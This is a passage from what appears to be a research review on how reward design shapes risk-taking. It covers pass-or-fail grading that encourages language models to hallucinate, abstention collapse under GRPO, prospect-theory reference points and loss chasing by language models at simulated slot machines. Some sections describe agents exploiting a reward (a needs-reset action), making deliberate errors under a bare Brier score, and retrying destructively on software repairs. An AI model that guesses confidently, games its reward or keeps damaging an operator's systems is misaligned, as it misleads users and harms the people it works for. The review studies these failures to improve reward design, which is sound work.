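Maximising the average margin can lead to this kind of overreaching. Suppose the program can either win by half a point for certain or take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of winning by 60 points and a 90 per cent chance of losing by 5. The gamble averages 1.5 points, so a program that maximises its average margin gives up the certain win to take it. The 2018 SAI paper had warned of this problem. A win-or-lose reward encourages gambles when the program is behind, while a reward for points can encourage them when it is level or ahead.

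Pasqualini and colleagues suggest that training on the score may directly cause the overreaching. Go programmers commonly argue that training on the score is unstable because one point can change the winner, and this could also explain the program's weakness. The experiment was a single training run and doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Its evaluation counted only wins, so it doesn't show whether the program would have been a good choice for someone who cared about points.

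### When only winning matters

A win-or-lose reward is defensible in a knockout tournament, where a player who loses by half a point goes out just like one who loses by 50. An invasion with a 5 per cent chance of success is then the right move if every other move loses, just as the losing football team in the first section was right to send everyone forward. Likewise, in Shepp's (2009) retelling of Dubins and Savage's story, the mafia will kill the gambler if she doesn't repay her debt, so keeping $25 would be no use to her.

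The Go experiments mostly support this defence. SAI won fewer games when it tried to gain points while behind, and the program trained on points alone was far weaker. SAI's developers turned the imaginary bonus off for its matches against a professional and a professional-level amateur because they wanted to win.

However, a correct objective doesn't guarantee good play. The recovery games suggest that considering the score can help a program win when its estimates are poor, even if only winning matters. The program could stop using the score once the game became close again. Morandin and colleagues proposed a variable setting of this kind for games that SAI was losing, but had not yet tested it.

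The defence is also weaker when a target stands in for something that comes in degrees, such as money. Suppose the trading agent's designer would get a bonus from reaching $100, on top of the $100 itself. Bold play leaves an average of $16 plus a 16 per cent chance of the bonus, while walking away leaves $25, so gambling is better only if the bonus is worth more than $56.25 (our arithmetic). The win-or-lose reward makes the agent gamble whatever the bonus is worth.

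## Does pass-or-fail grading teach language models to guess?

Developers often train and test language models with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under this scoring, a model that can't reliably answer a question is in much the same position as the trading agent with $25. "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, just as walking away with $25 scored the same as losing it, so a guess can't lower the model's score and might raise it.

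Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pass-or-fail grading keeps models hallucinating, or confidently stating plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under pass-or-fail grading a guess earns about 0.003 points on average, which is more than the zero points for not answering.

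### The guessing threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining earns 0. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)c points on average. As with the earlier failure penalties, the model does best to answer when p is above a fixed limit, here c/(1 + c).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance |
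|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

If abstaining earns a points instead of 0, the threshold becomes (a + c)/(1 + c). Penalising errors therefore doesn't discourage guessing if "I don't know" gets the same penalty. For example, with a = −1 and c = 1, the threshold is 0 again.

Whether a reward should encourage guessing depends on the user. A player in a pub quiz wants a guess, but for a nurse asking about a drug dose, a wrong answer may do far more harm than a right one does good. If an error does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Pass-or-fail grading also encourages guesses below that threshold, which do more harm than good on average.

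### Why hallucination persists

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to learn from a few examples. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays.

Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but pass-or-fail grading discourages this. Whatever the model believes about the possible answers, abstaining never has the highest expected score. If two models know the same facts and only one guesses when unsure, the guesser gets the higher score, so a developer who selects models by their scores will select the guesser. Letting a model search for information doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the model can still guess when the search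 fails.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, tests that developers use to compare models. Nine used pass-or-fail grading as their main measure and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but an admission of uncertainty might still score lower than a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 per cent correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75 per cent, but its own formula gives 3.) It recommends this rule for the main benchmarks, since a model that did well on a separate hallucination test could still score lower on them than a model that guesses.

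AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from 2025, subtracts a point for each error. Only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when it launched, according to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Any model with a negative score would have done better by declining every question.

### Training with a separate score for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues make an argument about incentives and don't train models to test it. More direct evidence comes from experiments that trained the same models with different rewards. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) both compared a pass-or-fail reward with a three-valued one, which gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one.

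Both teams trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models. Wei and colleagues used CRAG, a set of factual questions, and the table shows their results when the models could consult retrieved documents. Gao and colleagues used Natural Questions, without documents. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. We calculated the CRAG abstention rates by subtracting the other two percentages from 100.

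| Model and test | Original model | Pass-or-fail reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CRAG | 48.8 / 7.7 / 43.5 | 60.3 / 0.2 / 39.5 | 56.6 / 24.0 / 19.4 |
| Qwen, CRAG | 49.0 / 12.6 / 38.4 | 53.7 / 1.0 / 45.3 | 50.4 / 32.3 / 17.3 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |

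The pass-or-fail reward almost eliminated abstention in all four cases. It didn't always produce more errors, because training also improved accuracy. Llama's error rate fell because it had rarely abstained before training. Qwen had abstained on 32.5 per cent of the Natural Questions. After training it abstained on none, and its correct answers rose by 14 percentage points and its wrong answers by 18.5.

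The difference was clearest on a set of CRAG questions that Llama failed to answer correctly under almost every training method. Llama got nearly all of them wrong when trained with the pass-or-fail reward, but with the three-valued reward it abstained on 84.5 per cent and got 15.5 per cent wrong.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which imply thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 per cent. As the threshold rose, Llama's abstention rate on CRAG went from 15.4 to 24.0 to 33.7 per cent, and its error rate fell from 26.9 to 19.4 to 15.8 per cent. The researchers concluded that 0 was the best setting, but they measured truthfulness as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which by construction favours a 50 per cent threshold. Someone for whom errors are more harmful might prefer 0.5.

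*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can substantially reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

*TIAR* (2026) objects that the three-valued reward applies the same 50 per cent threshold to every question, however difficult. It proposes a reward for abstaining that is 1 when all the model's attempts at a question fail and 0 when half succeed. This may help a model learn when to abstain, but a fixed threshold isn't necessarily a defect, because the acceptable risk of error depends on how much harm an error does, which may be the same for easy and hard questions.

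In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), expressing uncertainty earned the same full point as a correct answer, and a wrong answer earned 0. By the formula above, the threshold is 100 per cent, so a model that maximised this reward alone would answer only when certain. In practice, the model mostly abstained on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and kept the original model's accuracy. The paper attributes this partly to a moderate KL penalty, which is commonly added to the reward to discourage a model from departing from its original behaviour.

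### Collapse into silence

A KL penalty doesn't always keep a model answering. Gao and colleagues found that the three-valued reward could push a model into what they call the "abstention trap". Their explanation depends on the training algorithm. Both teams used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

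When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always score above the group's average. Early in training, most of the groups that affected abstention were of this kind, so the model learned to abstain before it learned to answer. With batches of 64, it soon abstained on every question. Every response in a group then earned 0, so none was above average and learning stopped.

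Gao and colleagues changed the reward so that abstaining earns 1 if no response in the group is right, and −1 if at least one is. In a first stage of training, they also used an ordinary pass-or-fail reward for half of the data. Llama then answered 42.7 per cent of the Natural Questions correctly, abstained on 40.6 per cent and got 16.7 per cent wrong. It was more accurate than the model trained with the three-valued reward, but it also made more errors. One likely reason is that a single lucky answer in the group gives abstaining the same reward as a wrong answer, so the model again loses nothing by guessing on that question.

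When Gao and colleagues instead used only the pass-or-fail reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether. It also failed to recover in the second stage, because it produced no abstentions for the new reward to encourage.

In August 2026, Che and colleagues offered a more general explanation of the collapse. To illustrate with our own numbers, suppose a model faces 80 hard questions, each with a 25 per cent chance of being right, and 20 easy ones, each with a 95 per cent chance. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, answering a hard question loses 0.5 points on average and answering an easy one gains 0.9. Answering everything scores an average of −40 + 18 = −22, abstaining on everything scores 0, and answering only the easy questions scores an average of 18.

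The model should learn to answer only the easy questions. But if training mainly changes its general willingness to answer, the hard questions outweigh the easy ones and the model becomes less willing to answer any question. Its average reward meanwhile rises from −22 towards 0, so a developer watching it would think training was going well.

Once the model rarely answers, it has little chance to learn that the easy questions are worth answering. If it answers with probability P, the learning signal for that choice is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.001 when P is 0.001.

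Che and colleagues prove that the KL penalty's pull towards the model's original behaviour contains the same factor for this choice, so it fades along with the reward signal. The total penalty is also limited. If a model that originally answered 88 per cent of questions now answers none, it incurs a KL penalty of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, before weighting. With a typical weight of 0.01, that is only about 0.02 points per question (our arithmetic).

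The proof requires that answering everything loses points on average, that the choice to answer depends on a limited signal shared by all questions, and that the model can abstain during training. A model that could adjust its willingness to answer each question independently would not collapse.

GRPO also removes the effect of the penalty's size when answers become rare. Suppose a group of eight responses contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the wrong answer scores −2.65, whether the penalty was 1 or 100. A right answer in its place would score 2.65, so the effective penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50 per cent. Reward clipping had a similar effect on the Atari agents.

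### Simulated and trained models

The mathematical results describe a simplified model with four adjustable numbers. Che and colleagues simulated it with a penalty of 4.5, which implies a threshold of 82 per cent. When the simulated model had a strong signal of whether it knew the answer, the best policy was to answer 46.9 per cent of questions, but after training with this penalty it answered none. With a penalty of 1, it didn't stop answering, because its average accuracy of 55 per cent was above the 50 per cent threshold.

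They also fine-tuned a real language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, though at far below commercial scale. They did this three times on trivia questions, 80 per cent hard and 20 per cent easy, a mixture chosen so that answering everything would lose points. On 500 easy questions held back from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. The model could still answer these questions, getting 94 to 97 per cent right when the researchers forced it to respond.

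In a paired control, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The model kept answering the easy questions, which is good evidence that the penalties on the hard ones had caused it to stop answering.

A single run with the larger Qwen 2.5 7B also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, though only partly on average: the median probability returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65. None of the smaller model's runs recovered within 8,000 steps. All the runs used one model family and forced the first word to be either an answer marker or a refusal. Models that can refuse in any wording may behave differently.

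Che and colleagues suggest that the models in *TruthRL* avoided collapse because the penalty was only 1 and retrieved documents may have made the questions easy enough that answering everything would gain points overall. This doesn't easily explain the results without documents. In that setting, Qwen got only 35 per cent of the CRAG questions right even after pass-or-fail training, so answering everything would probably have lost points. Yet after training with the three-valued reward, it still answered about a third of them (our arithmetic).

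### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence r, a number from 0 to 1. Its reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − r)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α sets the importance of being right. After training, the designer shows users only the answers with a confidence above c/(1 + c). This also lets the designer change the threshold without retraining the model.

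The part of the reward without αY is a version of the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions. If the answer has a probability p of being right, this part averages 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)², so the model does best by reporting r = p. The model always answers, so it gets feedback on every question, and that feedback doesn't weaken as the model becomes less confident.

The Brier score alone would encourage deliberate errors. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time and reports 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, but one that always answers wrongly and reports 0 scores a perfect 1. Adding a reward for correct answers, weighted by α = 2, raises the first model's average to 1.39 and leaves the second's at 1. Che and colleagues show that α must be greater than 1 to completely remove the incentive for deliberate errors.

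In the simulation above, this method answered 44.2 per cent of questions, close to the ideal 46.9. In three runs with the 1.5B model, the share of questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47 per cent to between 78 and 81 per cent, while accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. A single 7B run ended with 98 per cent above the threshold and 94 per cent accuracy. However, the researchers took these confidence values from a separate readout of the model's internal state and did not test the confidence the model states in words.

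Clipping the score can bring the problem back. Suppose the threshold is 75 per cent and the designer gives every confidence below it the same score, on the grounds that the model won't answer there anyway. If a model reports 90 per cent confidence on a question it gets right only 20 per cent of the time, training will lower that confidence, but only as far as 75 per cent, because lowering it further doesn't change the reward.

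When Che and colleagues simulated this, the confidence settled at 0.7499 with a moderate penalty for moving away from the model's starting point. With a larger penalty, it settled above 0.75, so the model answered when it should not have. The clipped score still never penalised an honest report, but it no longer rewarded an honest report more than other reports below the threshold.

### Heavier penalties for confident errors

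Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CONFCLIP*, tried penalising confident errors without letting the model abstain. They changed the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −1, then multiplied the reward by the model's confidence, measured as the average probability it assigned to each piece of its own text.

Replacing 0 with −1 for wrong answers would have had no effect on its own under GRPO, which subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, making the two scales equivalent. The change matters here because the reward is multiplied by confidence, so a score of −1 penalises confident errors more than hesitant ones, while a score of 0 would treat them the same.

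Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 32 attempts per problem for AIME 2024.

| Test | 3B, GRPO | 3B, ConfClip | 7B, GRPO | 7B, ConfClip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.1 | 64.3 | 71.5 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K | 78.4 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 85.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.4 | 39.8 | 50.3 | 50.2 |

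Most of the gains are small. These tests measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the model became less inclined to guess. Like the drone with the failing motor, the model had no safe alternative.

The new reward also had the side effect of making some wrong answers more likely. Suppose that one of seven answers is right, with a confidence of 0.6, while three are wrong with a confidence of 0.9 and three are wrong with 0.3. The average reward is −0.43, and training reinforces the low-confidence wrong answers because their score of −0.3 is above that average. In a run with no limit on the confidence weights, the model soon produced only wrong answers, with confidence several orders of magnitude lower than in ordinary training.

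Zhang and colleagues fixed this by treating any confidence below 0.8 as 0.8. In the example, the average then falls to −0.61 and the low-confidence wrong answers score −0.8, so training discourages them. One right answer among seven samples always puts every wrong one below average, but by our calculation, one among the 14 samples they used for the 7B model doesn't always do so.

Clipping helped here because the original reward for confidence was faulty. If an answer has a probability p of being right, a confidence of s earns an average of s(2p − 1). The model therefore earns the most by stating full confidence when p is above one half and zero confidence when p is below one half. The Brier score, by contrast, gives the best average reward for a confidence equal to p, so clipping it removes useful information.

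### From single answers to long tasks

A model that guesses at a question gambles only once, because its turn then ends, but an agent that works through many steps can make its position worse with each attempt. SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, tests whether a model's software repair passes a set of checks. An agent that fails gets the same score whether it leaves the software as it found it or damages it.

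Suppose a repair is worth $100 to the operator. Each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and each failed attempt corrupts data that cost $30 to restore. One attempt loses the operator an average of $17. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds, up to ten times, has a 65 per cent chance of success but loses the operator an average of $111 (our arithmetic).

A penalty for wrong answers doesn't solve this. If the agent can see whether each attempt has worked, it can try ten times and then say that it couldn't complete the task. It never submits a wrong answer, so it is never penalised, however large the penalty. The reward has to reflect the damage from each attempt as well as the final result.

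The experiments in this section graded individual answers, so they don't show whether pass-or-fail rewards make agents take destructive shortcuts after repeated failure. An agent that takes such a shortcut might instead have misunderstood the task or copied the behaviour from its training text. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with different scores for failing and stopping, then compare what they do after the same number of failed attempts.

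## How do reference points change risk-taking after a loss?

After a loss, an agent may count the loss in its next choice or treat it as past, depending partly on the reference point of its reward. The best-known account comes from psychology. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) modelled how people choose between risky options, and *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the model and estimated typical values for its parameters.

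### After losing $100

In prospect theory, an outcome x has the value

(x − r)^0.88 if x is at or above the reference point r, and −2.25 × (r − x)^0.88 if it is below.

The loss weight of 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain. The exponent of 0.88 makes sensitivity fall with distance from the reference point, so the first $100 of a loss subtracts 129 points and the second subtracts only 109. The curve is therefore concave above the reference point and convex below it.

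Suppose an agent with these values has lost $100. It can stop, or bet another $100 on a fair coin.

| Reference point | Stop | Bet $100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | −129.5 | −119.1 | bet |
| Present level | 0 | −36.0 | stop |

If the agent still measures outcomes from its starting balance, stopping leaves it $100 down, while the bet leaves it either even or $200 down. If it measures from its current balance, stopping leaves it even, and the bet either wins or loses $100.

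An agent that measures gains and losses from its starting level would also take the bet with only a 46 per cent chance of winning, even though it would lose $8 on average. At even odds, the stake it would prefer is almost exactly $100, enough to recover its loss if it wins (our arithmetic). If the designer wants the agent to make money, taking the 46 per cent bet is risky recovery, and a flaw in the reward causes it.

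Raising the loss weight doesn't discourage gambling here, because neither option can take the agent above its reference point, so the weight multiplies both scores equally. Moving the reference point about a third of the way towards the present level is enough to make the agent prefer to stop (our arithmetic). If the reward no longer counts a past loss, the agent has no reason to try to win it back. KataGo's re-centred score term worked the same way.

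However, moving the reference point immediately after every loss can make the agent too cautious. Measuring gains and losses from its current level, it refuses an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, although the gamble gains $50 on average. By our calculation, the prize would have to exceed $251 for the agent to accept. This caution comes from the loss weight, so a designer could keep the moving reference point and drop the weight. A reward that is linear in money avoids both problems, since moving its reference point changes every option's score by the same amount. An agent with a linear reward may still behave as prospect theory predicts for other reasons, as Chen showed with an agent near failure.

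A reference point can also move slowly, or towards the wrong level. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulated agents that played repeated games and chose their moves with the prospect-theory function. Some measured gains and losses from a running average of their own payoffs, others from the payoff they expected, and others from a running average of their opponent's payoffs. Each round, the averages moved 5 per cent of the way towards the latest payoff. At that rate, the reference point in the $100 example would take about eight rounds to move far enough for the agent to stop betting. An agent that compares itself with a more successful opponent might count itself as behind indefinitely.

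Waldner and colleagues compared reference points in games including the Prisoner's Dilemma, but did not test loss chasing. In that game, betraying the other player gives a higher score whatever that player does, and almost every pairing settled on mutual betrayal whichever reference point the agents used.

### What the function applies to

A reinforcement learning agent receives many rewards, so its designer has to decide where to apply a function like this one. The function can act on each reward separately, on the whole return, or on the temporal-difference error. This error is the difference between the return the agent expected from an action and its revised estimate after seeing the result.

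Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, chose the temporal-difference error. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent adds a fraction α of this error to its estimate Q of an action's value. Shen and colleagues pass the error through a function u first:

Q ← Q + α × u(r + γ max Q′ − Q).

Here r is the reward and max Q′ is the estimated value of the best next action. The full rule also subtracts a constant, which was zero in the experiment. A loss is now any result worse than the agent expected, so a reward of −5 counts as a gain if the agent expected −10.

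The next table shows our calculations of how the parameters 0.88 and 2.25 affect two choices. In the first, the agent has already lost $100 and can stop or bet $100 on a fair coin. In the second, it has lost nothing but must either lose $100 for certain or take an even chance of losing $200 or nothing.

| Function applied to | What counts as a loss | Already $100 down | Certain loss ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
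| Each reward | a negative reward | stops | gambles |
| Temporal-difference error | a result worse than expected | stops | accepts the loss |
| Whole return, counted from the start | a total below the starting level | gambles | gambles |

The agent chases a past loss only when the function is applied to the whole return. When the function is applied to each reward, the penalty for a past loss is already fixed and doesn't affect the agent's next choice, but the agent will still gamble to avoid a certain future loss. When the function is applied to the temporal-difference error, the agent learns to expect the certain loss and values it at −$100, but it values the gamble at −$143 because negative errors weigh more than positive ones.

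The temporal-difference method can still produce reckless agents if sensitivity falls quickly enough as gains and losses grow. One of Shen and colleagues' illustrative functions has an exponent of 0.5 and a loss weight of 1.5. Suppose an action gains $10 nine times in ten and loses $100 the other time, an average loss of $1. With this function, the agent learns a value of about +$7 for the action, so it prefers the action to doing nothing. With an exponent of 0.88 and a loss weight of 2.25, it learns a value of about −$9 and declines (our arithmetic). The lower exponent gives a rare large loss little weight, much as a bounded penalty does.

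Shen and colleagues proved that their method converges if the slope of the function stays between two positive limits. The prospect-theory curve breaks this condition very close to the reference point and very far from it, so they suggest approximating the curve in those regions.

An experiment then tested which version best described people. Thirty volunteers played stockbrokers in an 80-round game. In each round, they made three decisions to invest between 0 and 3 euros, and the size of each investment determined which market they entered next. Investing heavily throughout gave the highest average return, while investing little led to an average loss. Seventeen people mostly followed the best path, six followed the most cautious one, and seven showed no clear preference.

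The researchers compared the models using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The model that applied the function to each reward scored 23 points lower than ordinary Q-learning, and the model that applied it to the temporal-difference error scored 500 points lower. In the better model, most people were risk-averse about results that exceeded their expectations and risk-seeking about results that fell short. This is good evidence that expectations served as a reference point in this game. But no model used a player's running total as the reference point, so the experiment doesn't show whether people also chased earlier losses.

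### Scoring the whole return

Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the function to the total reward of an episode. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy for whole episodes, then makes the actions from high-scoring episodes more likely. Lepel and Barakat derive the scores for this method when the objective is the 1992 version of prospect theory instead of the expected return.

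The best action now depends on how much the agent has already won or lost, so the agent needs to know its running total. Lepel and Barakat prove that a policy needs only the current state, the running total and the time. An agent that couldn't see its running total would have to act the same whether it was $100 up or $100 down, so it couldn't take extra risks only when it was behind. In practice, it could often infer the total from other information, such as its remaining budget.

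The 1992 theory also distorts probabilities, giving unlikely outcomes too much weight. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, a 95 per cent chance of a loss has a weight of only 85 per cent. Suppose an agent that is $100 down can stake money on a 5 per cent chance of getting back to its starting level, and loses the stake if it fails. At fair odds the stake would be $5.26. The curved value function alone would lead the agent to stake up to $6, but adding the distorted probabilities raises that to $20 (our arithmetic). The distortion adds much more to the appeal of a long shot than the curve does.

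Lepel and Barakat assume that the designer knows the preferences of the people an agent serves and wants the agent to match them. Their examples include choosing treatments for a patient in pain. If the designer's losses are only monetary, the same objective would teach the agent to chase losses that the designer would rather accept.

### Loss aversion in a trading agent

*Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (He, 2026) tried the simpler idea of increasing the penalty for each losing step. A Q-learning agent could buy, sell or hold an asset whose price followed a simulated random walk of 200 steps. The agent's reward was the change in the value of its portfolio, and the paper multiplied negative rewards by 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3.

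Multipliers of 1.5 and 2 did not consistently improve on the ordinary reward, and with 2.5 and 3 the agent's cumulative returns fell faster. He conjectures that heavier penalties may have made the agent too cautious to trade, or may have made it seek risk when it faced a certain loss. He reported returns and a measure of return relative to risk, but neither shows how the agent changed its trades after losing money.

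He's reward gives the agent no reason to seek risk in this way. It multiplies losses by a constant, so the penalty grows in proportion to the loss. With a multiplier of 3, a certain loss of $100 scores −300, and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing also averages −300. The agent would prefer the gamble only if each additional dollar lost counted for less than the one before. The reference point also resets to the portfolio's current value at every step, so earlier losses don't affect how the next gain or loss is scored.

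The experiment was a weak test of loss aversion. No strategy can profit on average from a random walk. Agents that began with some of the asset did much better than agents that began with none, perhaps because the price happened to rise. He also doesn't say whether the cumulative returns include the multiplier. If they do, a larger multiplier would reduce them even if the agent made the same trades.

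### Rewards with a set point

Some rewards have a built-in reference point. A homeostatic reward imitates a drive such as hunger, which pushes an animal towards a set point. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines the reward for a step as how much that step reduces the drive.

Suppose a robot's set point is a battery charge of 80 per cent, and its drive is the square of the distance from that level. At 20 per cent, gaining 10 points of charge reduces the drive from 3,600 to 2,500, for a reward of 1,100. At 70 per cent, the same gain gives a reward of 100. At the set point, any change gives a negative reward. Above it, the robot earns reward by using up the excess.

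This robot doesn't gamble when its battery is low. At 20 per cent, an even chance of reaching 40 or 0 per cent would give an average drive of 4,000, which is worse than the present 3,600. Squaring the distance from the set point makes each further loss matter more, whereas in prospect theory each further loss matters less. If the drive were instead the square root of the distance, the robot would prefer the gamble, because its average drive would be 7.63 rather than 7.75 (our arithmetic). The shape of the drive, rather than the set point itself, therefore determines how an agent behaves when it is far below the set point.

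Limiting the drive can also make gambling attractive again. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used squared drives but kept each need between 0 (fully satisfied) and 1. An agent with a single need at 0.9 might face an even chance of lowering or raising it by 0.4. Without the limit, the gamble would raise the average drive from 0.81 to 0.97. With the limit, the need can rise only to 1, so the average drive falls to 0.625 and the gamble becomes attractive (our arithmetic). The limit also creates a flat region at 0, because further relief earns nothing.

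Metoyer tested whether an agent would exploit a bounded reward by satisfying its needs directly instead of doing its task, but did not test gambles of this kind. In a simple grid world, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It had needs to explore, to grasp objects and to open doors, each starting at 0.5. Without discounting, the homeostatic rewards in an episode add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so they can't exceed 0.75 (three times 0.5 squared), however often the agent relieves its needs.

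Metoyer then gave the agent an extra action that reset all its needs to zero. The standard learning algorithm PPO solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, the figures were 20 of 20 without the reset and none of 20 with it. Most of the agents in the first task kept behaving almost randomly and did not learn the highest-earning strategy, which was to press the reset and then pursue the goal.

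The reward was not at fault by the first section's test. Metoyer calculated that the best solving routes earned at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts in the first task, while an episode that failed to reach the goal could earn at most 0.75. The learning failed instead, perhaps because frequent resets gave even a nearly random policy most of the available relief. In one setting, subtracting 0.1 points per reset raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 20 out of 20, while subtracting 0.01 raised it only to 3. Bounding a reward around a set point therefore limits what an agent can gain from exploiting it, but doesn't ensure that the agent learns the task.

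### Loss chasing by language models

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models for loss chasing, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model started with $100 at a simulated slot machine and could stop at any time. The machine paid three times the stake 30 per cent of the time, an average loss of 10 cents per dollar bet. Some games fixed the stake at $10, while others let the model choose any stake from $5 to $100.

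With fixed stakes, the models went bankrupt in 0 to 3 per cent of games. When they could choose their stakes, the rate ranged from 5 per cent for Gemma 2 9B to 72 per cent for Llama. Part of the difference comes from the larger stakes available, but three of the models went bankrupt more often when choosing their stakes even if the maximum was the same in both versions.

Lee and colleagues measured loss chasing by how much the stake grew as a share of the remaining balance after a loss. On average, the share grew by 58 per cent when the models chose their stakes and by 10 per cent when the stake was fixed at $10. But the share rises after a loss even if the stake stays the same. A model that stakes $10 of its $100, loses, and stakes $10 again has raised its share from 10 to 11.1 per cent. Repeating a $50 stake from the same starting balance would double the share, so the fixed $10 games don't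 fully correct for this effect. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the share as a measure of exposure to risk. It also grew by 28 per cent after a win, so the models did not raise their stakes only to recover losses.

A further test with Llama separated the freedom to choose a stake from the freedom to change it.

| Stake | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| $70 in every round | 2% |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% |
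| Model chooses in every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Model chooses in every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the model goes bankrupt more often because it can choose again after a loss. The table supports this, but being able to change the stake also affected whether the model played at all. With a fixed stake, Llama usually stopped at its first loss, and in a similar run it placed no bet in 44 of 100 games. When it could change its stake, it played for about 16 rounds.

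Targets had a separate effect on bankruptcy. In another game, the models could leave with their money or choose between three investments, all of which lost money on average. When the prompt told them to set their own target, the bankruptcy rate rose from about 19 per cent to 36 per cent. They raised their target during play in nearly half of these games, compared with 11 to 17 per cent of games without the instruction. Telling them to maximise their reward did not raise the bankruptcy rate.

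Prospect theory offers one possible explanation. A target above the present balance can act as a reference point, so an agent with $100 and a target of $200 evaluates its options as if it had lost $100. If it raises the target as it gets closer, it stays below its reference point. But Lee and colleagues didn't fit a prospect-theory function to the choices, so their results don't confirm this explanation.

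The models' written reasoning fits the explanation only partly. In the riskier conditions, the models often wrote that they had to recover their losses. Lee and colleagues also describe models that reset their reference point after a loss and then used the new one to justify a bolder bet. This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which the agent stopped betting once it reset its reference point to its present balance. But a model that aims to win back its losses has set its reference point above its balance, where the incentive to gamble remains.

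These experiments varied the prompts and betting rules but not the training rewards, so they don't show how a training reward affects behaviour. The models may have learned to write like losing gamblers from their training text. *Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models trained with and without a form of loss aversion. The loss-averse models gave 34 per cent more attention to words such as "might" and "possibly", but this doesn't establish that they would stop betting after a loss.

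## Which forms of reward shaping reduce risky recovery?

When an agent gambles because its reward favours the gamble, the designer can try reward shaping, which means adding terms to the reward. The best-known form provably leaves the best policy unchanged. It therefore adds no new faults to a good reward, but it also preserves any gamble that a faulty reward favours. To remove such a gamble, the designer has to change which policy is best, and every way of doing that has side effects.

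### Potential-based shaping

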